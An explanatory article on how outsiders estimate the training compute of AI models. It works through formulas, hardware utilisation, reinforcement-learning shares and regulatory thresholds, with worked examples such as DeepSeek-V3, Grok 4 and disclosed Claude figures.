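# Uncertainty in estimates of AI training compute: how assumptions about training shape the result

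## What training compute is and what must be assumed to estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros).

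A FLOP is a unit of computation, while chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because both are often written as "FLOPs" or "FLOPS".

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders estimate it. They usually want to know either how much compute an existing model used or how much a future model would need to learn a task that no system can yet do. Both are measured in FLOP, but the two kinds of estimate rest on different assumptions and have errors of very different sizes.

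Regulators need compute figures for models that exist or soon will. Under the European Union's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that was still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and requires the largest developers of such models to publish a safety framework. Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can calculate it before the finished model can be tested, and because, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's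 Joint Research Centre, it tracks both capability and cost. It does so imperfectly. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU threshold raised to 10^26, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to any update.

Forecasters use the same figures to extend past trends, and to guess when enough compute will exist for some ability that AI systems lack.

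### One training step

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Training changes the parameters by repeating a three-part step many thousands of times.

In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of tokens through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass requires about two FLOP per parameter per token.

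In the backward pass, the computer compares those probabilities with the token that came next and works back through the model's layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer requires two calculations, each taking about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. One finds how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's input changed, which the layer before it needs for its own calculations.

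The final step is the update, which moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This happens once per batch, so it takes a very small share of the compute when batches are large. The original transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was trained with 300,000 updates on batches of 25,000 tokens.

Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters needs roughly six billion FLOP for every token of training text. This rule doesn't hold for image networks, which apply the same parameters many times, or for the table that converts tokens into numbers, which holds many parameters but performs no arithmetic. Some large language models send each token through only part of the network. Estimates for these models should count only the active parameters, which are the ones that process a given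 token.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The step above describes pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Its compute is convenient to estimate because the text already exists and every token in it corrects the model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem. A program or another model scores the attempt, and the training update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes compute too, and can take far more than the updates. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the resulting move about 10^11. An analyst who counted only the training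 updates would underestimate the total by a factor of more than 500.

An estimator must decide which operations count before measuring any of them. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Failed experiments that taught the staff something do not count, and neither does training a separate model to score the samples. A different rule could give a different total for the same model, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

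For several years this hardly mattered for language models. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with staff of Google DeepMind. Developers then found that reinforcement learning (RL) could greatly improve a model's performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised its R1-Zero model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 71 per cent in 8,000 RL steps, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI also estimated that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, an RL stage that began with a tenth of pretraining's compute would match it within four to seven months.

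Pretraining alone therefore gives a poor picture of a recent model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published internal figures on three successive versions of its Claude Sonnet model. They had almost the same pretraining loss (the measure of how badly a model predicts text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of general capability, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kaplan attributed gaps of this kind to large-scale RL. The same disclosure put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, many of them far below, so a model can evidently be near the frontier and still fall under California's threshold.

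### Two meanings of "training time"

"How long did it take to train?" is an ambiguous question, and much confusion about compute estimates comes from the ambiguity.

One way to measure a training run is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran. Four chips running for five days make 20 chip-days. For GPT-4, leaked data analysed by the firm SemiAnalysis suggest about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days, or some 2.3 to 2.5 million chip-days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* repeats the figure. To convert chip-days into compute, an estimator has to know, or assume, which chip was used and what share of its peak speed went into useful work. A newer H100 does about as much work as three A100s, and no chip sustains its advertised peak speed through a real training run.

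Training length can also be measured by experience, meaning how many tokens the model processed, games it played or tasks it attempted before it had learned. A developer who doubles the number of chips can roughly halve the clock time, but the model still has to process the same amount of text. Clock time therefore depends heavily on the developer's budget, while the experience needed depends on the task and the method of learning.

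Either kind of record can be used to estimate the total for an existing model. One method multiplies the number of chips by the running time and the useful speed of each chip, and the other multiplies the number of tokens by the operations each token requires. The two results should roughly agree. Erben and colleagues report that, across 23 pairs of such estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

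Forecasters cannot check an estimate against the chips used and the length of the training run, because the model does not exist yet. They must instead estimate how much experience a model would need before it could do the task, and how much compute each unit of experience would take. The effective horizon length is forecasters' term for how much a model must process before it gets useful feedback. It is short for next-token prediction, where feedback is immediate, but may be very long for a project that takes hours and is graded only at the end. If feedback comes once per hour of work instead of once per second, the horizon is 3,600 times longer and the compute estimate, all else equal, is 3,600 times higher.

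### Why errors multiply

Take an invented training run whose compute is a product of three factors:

**compute = chips × seconds × useful FLOP per chip per second**

A training run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with each chip performing 10^14 useful FLOP per second, would be estimated at 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If each of the three inputs was too low by a factor of 1.5, a modest error on its own, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). The true figure would then be 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the threshold.

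Errors in the factors do not always go in the same direction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and independent errors in a sum partly cancel. For three equally uncertain factors, the typical error on the logarithmic scale is √3 (about 1.7) times the error in one factor, rather than three times.

| Each factor is off by | Total, if all three err in the same direction | Total, typically, if the errors are independent |
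|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4× | 2.0× |
| 2× | 8× | 3.3× |
| 10× | 1,000× | 54× |

An estimator needs a reason to use the more reassuring right-hand column, because a single mistaken belief, such as thinking a project was larger than it was, can inflate the estimates of both the number of chips and the number of days.

Because errors behave this way, specialists state estimates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. This scale also suits the wide range of historical values. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of milestone systems in which training compute rises from about 10^4 FLOP in the 1950s to nearly 10^24 in 2022. A factor of two is 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with that range of about twenty.

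An error of a factor of two can still matter when a model's compute is close to a legal threshold, as the invented run above shows. Erben and colleagues note, however, that doubling an estimate of 2 × 10^25 only raises it to 4 × 10^25, which is a small change compared with the tenfold steps between thresholds. The European Commission asks developers for figures accurate to within 30 per cent, a stricter standard, because they have their own logs.

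An error of a factor of two differs in kind from an error of a factor of a thousand. Errors of about two arise when the estimator understands the training process but lacks a measurement. For instance, some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip specifications count two, so an analyst who mixes the conventions is off by a factor of two. A specification sheet or a sentence from the developer can resolve such errors. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of two corresponds to only five to six months of growth, while a factor of a thousand corresponds to about four and a half years.

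Forecasts of training compute can be wrong by a factor of a thousand when nobody knows how quickly models will learn. The speculative forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* starts from a rough pattern in which past models with ten times the compute could complete tasks about five times as long, measured by the time a human would take. Extended far enough, the pattern implies that a system would need around 10^35 FLOP to succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person a century. The post acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, so the fivefold figure is uncertain. If tasks had to become a million times longer, a fivefold gain in length per tenfold increase in compute would mean using 8.6 orders of magnitude more compute. A fourfold gain would require ten orders of magnitude, which is 24 times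 as much compute as in the fivefold case. A threefold gain would require 12.6, or about ten thousand times as much as in the fivefold case. Records of chips or running hours cannot show which figure is right, because the answer depends on how quickly models learn long tasks.

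## Estimating a documented training run

Some developers publish a model's size, the amount of text they trained it on and the hours their chips ran. An outsider can then estimate the training compute both by counting operations and by multiplying chip time by chip speed. Sevilla and colleagues credit both methods to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, is a good worked example because DeepSeek published the inputs for both methods.

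### Counting operations

For a language model, this method comes down to one line:

**compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The backward pass takes four because it involves two calculations, each with one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

Both calculations start from a number for each of a layer's outputs that measures how much the model's error would change if that output changed. To find a parameter's effect on the error, the chip multiplies the number for the parameter's output by the parameter's input and adds the result to a running total for the batch. To find an input's effect, the chip multiplies each output's number by the parameter connecting that output to the input, then adds the products.

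DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold.

The formula counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but most of them are in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these blocks. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well over the threshold.

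The number of tokens includes repeats, so a developer who trains on the same trillion tokens four times has processed four trillion. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how the organisation fills in its database, therefore includes the number of passes in the formula. An analyst who knew only the dataset's size and assumed a single pass would underestimate this run's compute by a factor of four.

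The formula also leaves out the computation a language model does when it compares each token with others in the same passage. These comparisons, known as attention, involve no parameters, and the computation they require per token grows with the length of the passage. Epoch AI's formulas for individual layers imply that, in a transformer of standard proportions, attention adds a fraction of about L/6W to the formula's total, where L is the length of the passage in tokens and W is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). With a width of 7,000 and passages of 4,096 tokens, that is about 10 per cent. With passages of 128,000 tokens, it is about 300 per cent, so the formula would give only a quarter of the true figure.

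*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's own counts of operations for four models, using passages of 4,096 tokens. The table compares these counts with an estimate of six operations per active parameter.

| Model | Active parameters | Simple formula, billion FLOP per token | DeepSeek's count, billion FLOP per token | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
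| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | −19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | −11% |
| Qwen-72B | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | +10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | −1% |

At 250 billion operations per token, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP rather than 3.3 × 10^24.

Even that figure depends on how attention operations are counted. The model uses only earlier tokens to predict each token, so about half of the possible comparisons between tokens serve no purpose, but some analysts count them anyway. Zhao and colleagues give the speed of the training run both ways: 385 trillion operations per second per chip without the useless half, and 432 trillion with it. The run processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, so the higher speed gives about 280 billion operations per token, or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for all of pretraining. The extra 30 billion operations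 per token are the useless half of the attention work. The useful half accounts for nearly all of the gap between 222 and 250 billion in the table.

### Multiplying chip time by chip speed

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

**compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed that goes into useful training operations. Developers often combine the number of chips and the training time into a single figure, in chip-hours. The programmer Simon Willison's *DeepSeek v3* quotes DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about ten billion chip-seconds. The speeds and utilisation rates that Zhao and colleagues report imply a peak of about 988 trillion operations per second per chip at 16-bit precision. Running at that speed without pause, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

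Epoch AI considers hardware utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent typical for large training runs. That range gives an estimate of 3.0 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which includes all three totals from counting operations (3.3, 3.7 and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP).

If the operation count is right, utilisation can be calculated from the same numbers by dividing 3.3 × 10^24 by 9.9 × 10^24, which gives 33 per cent. Zhao and colleagues measured 39 per cent, partly because they included attention and partly because the 2.788 million hours cover more than pretraining. At the pace they report, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 2.67 million chip-hours. That leaves about 120,000 hours, 4 per cent of the total, for later stages of training and any lost time.

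According to Willison, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours and used 15 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used H100 chips, which have the same 16-bit peak as the H800, so the implied utilisation is again 33 per cent.

### Choosing a utilisation rate

Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they wait for data from memory or other chips. Zhao and colleagues timed one DeepSeek-V3 training step at 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when chips sat idle while others finished their share of the work. Up to 20 of the processing units on each chip also handled communication instead of training arithmetic.

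When developers don't report hardware utilisation, Epoch AI's 2022 guide recommended assuming 30 per cent for large language models and 40 per cent for other networks. It drew on scattered reports. GPT-3 ran at about 25 per cent and Google's GShard at 39 per cent. Researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft who tried to maximise utilisation reached 43 to 52 per cent, and Google reported 56.5 per cent for LaMDA.

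If the true value is within the current range of 30 to 50 per cent, an estimator who assumes 40 per cent will overestimate compute by at most a third. For a run as inefficient as GPT-3's, the same assumption would give an estimate too high by a factor of 1.6.

### Number format

Chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so manufacturers list separate peak speeds for 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats. DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and the H800's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. Using the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit peak halves the implied utilisation, from 33 to 17 per cent, although the chips did the same work.

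This causes no error as long as the utilisation rate was calculated from the same peak. Zhao and colleagues calculated their 39 per cent from the 16-bit peak, even though much of the training ran in 8-bit. A reader who applied that rate to the 8-bit peak would get 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the right answer. Applying Epoch AI's usual range to the 8-bit peak causes the same problem, because the range comes mostly from experience with 16-bit training.

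| How the estimator proceeds | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3, FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens (a mistake) | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek's own count per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip time at the 16-bit peak, 30–50% utilisation | 3.0–5.0 × 10^24 |
| Chip time at the 8-bit peak, 30–50% utilisation | 5.9–9.9 × 10^24 |

For older models, the estimator often has to guess the number format. OpenAI disclosed that training its 2020 model Image GPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, but Epoch AI could not find the format used. It assumed 16-bit because a large company had good reason to use the faster option. Using the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, it estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100.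 Its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits, and Epoch AI estimates that these unknowns alone could change the result by a factor of four.

Epoch AI makes no allowance for precision in the final count. An 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just as a 32-bit operation does.

### Lost work and missing records

Chip-hours can include work the developer had to discard. Zhao and colleagues list crashed machines, failed chips, memory errors and dropped network connections among the faults that interrupt long runs and often force an expensive restart. Such faults become more likely as the number of chips grows. If the published hours include the repeated work, the chip-time estimate will include it too, but the operation count will not, because it starts from the tokens in the finished run. For DeepSeek-V3 the difference must be small,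 since only 4 per cent of the hours remain after pretraining.

Experiments and abandoned runs are harder to account for, because published figures usually cover only the final model. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) cites research finding that such runs can account for at least half of a model's total environmental footprint. Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of training compute. It argues that the final design is what others would need to reproduce, and that developers seldom report the rest.

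Most developers do not report even the final run in full. Morand and colleagues looked at 897 models in Epoch AI's database and found both the training time and the number of chips for only 131 of them, or 15 per cent. If the type of chip is missing, an estimator can use the average speed of chips in that year's papers. An average does not help when the number of chips is missing, since MedBERT used one chip and GPT-4 reportedly used about 25,000. Unless the developer has published the model's size and data, the estimator then has to treat the training run as secret and use other kinds of evidence.

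### How well the two methods agree

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation is hard to guess, but it advises using both methods as a check. When it compared them on a few models in 2022, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7, and it concluded that the two methods tend to agree within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues found an average gap of a factor of 1.4, which is consistent with this.

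Morand and colleagues made a larger comparison in their study of energy use and emissions. For each of 119 models, they divided the database's FLOP figure by the chip's peak speed to get the chip-hours the run would have needed at full speed. Dividing that by the chip-hours the developer reported should give the run's utilisation. For 19 models, or 16 per cent, the result was either above 100 per cent, which is impossible, or below 10 per cent, which they also treated as an anomaly.

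Many of these anomalies arose because the two figures covered different training. Some of the models were fine-tuned, meaning a developer had trained an existing model further on a smaller set of data. For these models, the FLOP figure included the training of the original model, while the chip-hours covered only the fine-tuning. In other cases, Epoch AI had used a peak chip speed that differed from the one in the manufacturer's data. An outsider who finds a gap much larger than a factor of two should therefore check what both figures cover before doubting the arithmetic.

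A line fitted to the other 100 models gave a utilisation of about 27 per cent and explained 98 per cent of the variation in chip-hours. This is weaker support for the two methods than the 98 per cent suggests. The fit uses a logarithmic scale, and the runs differ so much in size that errors of a factor of two would barely affect the fit. Morand and colleagues had also removed the worst mismatches before fitting the line. Epoch AI had calculated some of the FLOP figures from chip time, so for those models the comparison partly recovers a utilisation rate that Epoch AI had assumed.

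It is still reasonable to expect an estimate for a well-documented run to be within a factor of two of the true figure. Epoch AI's own database allows a wider margin, labelling such estimates "Confident", which means a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies within a factor of three of the estimate.

### What the law counts as training compute

Both methods can be accurate for pretraining and still give the wrong total if a regulator also counts other stages. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a developer must count all compute that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pretraining, synthetic data, fine-tuning and other activities that improve the model's capabilities, which includes reinforcement learning. The guidelines are not legally binding,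 but they set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act and will guide its enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

The operation count can also cover synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per active parameter per token, compared with six for training. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 generated a trillion tokens of synthetic text, it would use 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. Training a model of that size on all of the text would add 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. For reinforcement learning, the estimator adds two operations per active parameter for every token generated and six for every token used in an update.

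Outsiders usually don't know the number of tokens. DeepSeek used its R1 models, which specialise in reasoning, to improve V3 after pretraining. Under the Commission's rule, the compute R1 used to write private training examples would count, but the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens covers only the pretraining text. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supported compute as a practical measure for now but argued that developers could not feasibly track the compute used to generate synthetic data.

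According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller or more efficient version of a general-purpose model still counts as a general-purpose model, so a developer cannot avoid the obligations by shrinking it. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

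The Commission accepts either method of estimation. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that developers must keep a record of how they made the estimate. The permitted error of 30 per cent is tight even for someone with complete logs. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula and 4.1 × 10^24 with every attention comparison included, so the choice of convention alone can change the answer by 26 per cent.

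California's SB 53 has a shorter rule, with a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law contains no rule on synthetic data and no margin of error. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data for it. Under the Commission's method, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but in California the developer could argue that the synthetic data doesn't count and the model is under the threshold.

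## Estimating a training run whose details are secret

DeepSeek and Meta published enough for outsiders to calculate their training compute directly. Most leading American developers treat training compute as a trade secret, so outsiders have to infer each input to the calculation from something the developer cannot easily hide, such as the price of the product, the speed of its answers or the electricity its data centre draws.

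### Active parameters, from price and speed

Running a finished model takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, so the price of a token gives some indication of the model's size. Suppose a hypothetical model costs customers $3 per million input tokens. If the developer keeps 70 per cent of that as gross margin, it spends 90 cents on each million tokens. Epoch AI puts the rental price of an H100 chip at about $2 an hour, and at 40 per cent utilisation the chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. The 90 cents therefore buys 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 640 billion per token. At two FLOP per parameter, that implies 320 billion active parameters.

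The margin and the utilisation are both guesses. With a 50 per cent margin, the same price implies 530 billion parameters. With the original margin and 20 per cent utilisation, it implies 160 billion.

A model's output speed gives a rough upper limit on the number of parameters it uses per token, because the chips must read all of those parameters from memory to write each token. If a server can read 24 trillion bytes a second and the model writes 60 tokens a second, it reads at most 400 billion bytes per token, which is 400 billion parameters stored at one byte each or 200 billion at two. Some techniques let a larger model reach the same speed. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. A model may also be smaller than its speed suggests if it is slow because it shares its server with many other users.

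### Tokens, from open models

Estimators can't tell from a finished model how much text it was trained on, so they usually borrow a ratio of tokens to parameters from a model whose developer published the figures. These ratios vary widely. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 on 400 per active parameter. For a secret model with 100 billion active parameters, the first ratio gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the second gives 2.4 × 10^25. The EU threshold falls between these two estimates.

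Part of the gap comes from design, since DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token and Llama uses all of them. Knowing which design a model uses can narrow the range, but developers often keep that secret too.

### Chips and days, from the data centre

Large clusters are hard to conceal because they need power and are housed in buildings that satellites photograph. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 draws at most 700 watts, that the other equipment roughly doubles this, that cooling and power conversion add a fifth, and that the average draw in training is three quarters of the peak. These assumptions give an average of about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so a site that draws 130 megawatts for training could be running about 100,000 H100s.

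Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. These ranges give 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days, or 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Satellite pictures show how many chips a building could hold, but not how many were used to train one model, so the top of such a range is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

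The best-known estimate of this kind is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training the model took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and called this the largest known training run. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated the chip time at 246 million H100-hours. It started from what was known about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, relying on company statements that it described as often vague.

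The two figures are only roughly consistent. At their peak 16-bit rate, the chips would have performed 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies 57 per cent utilisation, above the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI considers typical. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, the implied utilisation falls to 29 per cent, close to the typical range. If it used 16-bit arithmetic at a typical 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be only 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's published figures for cost ($490 million) and electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) cannot confirm the chip-hours, because it calculated both from them.

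### The RL share, from company remarks

Developers sometimes boast about their reinforcement learning (RL) compute by comparing it with an earlier model's. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* notes that xAI said it had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

A ratio like this leaves Grok 4's total compute uncertain, because the total also depends on how much of Grok 3's compute went to RL. Suppose that both models had the same amount of pretraining, and that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in all, as Epoch AI estimates. The company's remark would then be consistent with a Grok 4 total of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP if RL made up 1 per cent of Grok 3's total, or 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP if it made up 10 per cent.

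Whether "compute" means operations or chip time also matters. Models spend much of RL generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than training on text. Epoch AI, in an analysis of development spending, assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that split its chip time evenly between pretraining and RL would have done only a third of its operations in RL.

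GPT-5 shows how much an estimate can depend on judgements about a company's behaviour. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of its estimate for Grok 4. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and the publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to keep up. If Epoch AI is right, an estimate based on that trend would have been 20 times too high.

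Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that RL methods that emerged around September 2024 made it possible to cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI calls this figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. According to the article, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not have the time or spare compute to try these methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. This account of OpenAI's incentives is plausible, but it supports the conclusion that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 better than it supports any particular estimate.

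If RL used between a hundredth as much compute as pretraining and the same amount, not knowing the exact figure makes the estimate of total compute wrong by at most a factor of two. A wrong assumption about the model's size can cause a larger error.

### Why a wrong guess about size counts twice

Suppose an estimator has guessed the number of active parameters, N, and takes the number of tokens to be some fixed multiple of it, r. The usual formula then becomes:

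**compute ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²**

The guessed model size now affects the compute estimate twice, once directly and once through the estimated amount of training data. An estimator who thinks the model is twice as large as it is will therefore overestimate compute by a factor of four. In the pricing example above, changing the assumed margin from 70 to 50 per cent raised the estimated size by a factor of 1.7, and it would raise the estimated compute by a factor of 2.8.

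If an estimator infers the number of training tokens from the parameter count, any error in the parameter count enters the compute estimate twice. A reported number of tokens would remove this dependence, and the error would then count only once. Independent evidence about the chips would also remove it. Without either, a parameter count inferred from a price list is much less precise than it looks.

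### Compute from test scores

When even prices and chips are of little help, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the secret model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid known compute values and estimated them from the other models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

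The largest error among the published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. DeepSeek had trained the model unusually efficiently, and the method counted that efficiency as extra compute. Epoch AI did not apply the curves to Gemini 2.0 Pro because improved methods would make the model's compute look larger than it was, and it also excluded reasoning models such as o1.

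Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 show why the exclusion was wise. The mismatch between pretraining loss and capability that Kaplan found in Claude Sonnet also appears in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet IT之家 reports scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Anyone who inferred compute from these scores would mistake gains from RL for extra pretraining.

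### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outside estimates of a secret model's training compute can rarely be checked directly. An exception came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) disclosed information about Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated and expanded the disclosure the same day. Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably lower, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

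The claim is narrower than some readers took it to be. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described it as a statement about Anthropic's frontier models "for the most part". Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes compute estimates there, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The statement allows for exceptions among the largest models. Nesov thinks the two largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, while some versions of Opus probably used less.

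Counting by release also gives small models the same weight as large ones. Anthropic's range includes the smaller Haiku and Sonnet. If these made up much of the year's output, the claim could easily be true of "most" models, so its mention of frontier models is the informative part.

The statement's compute total includes RL, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification by McCandlish on Twitter. This makes the statement considerably stronger, because a model that used less than 10^26 FLOP in total, and as much for RL as for pretraining, must have used less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. The clarification does not settle how to treat synthetic data. If a larger Claude had written private training text for a smaller one, the European Commission would count the compute used to generate it.

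The disclosure gives an upper limit and a direction, but no exact values. An estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of the models would have been at least three times too high, and possibly ten times.

### How one estimator revised a guess

Nesov had published such an estimate for the Opus 4 series and revised it in the reply to backslashN. The totals in the last row come from multiplying the inputs. Nesov states the earlier total, 3 × 10^26, but not the new one.

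| Input | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Hardware used for pretraining | about 50,000 H100s' worth | about 25,000 H100s' worth |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

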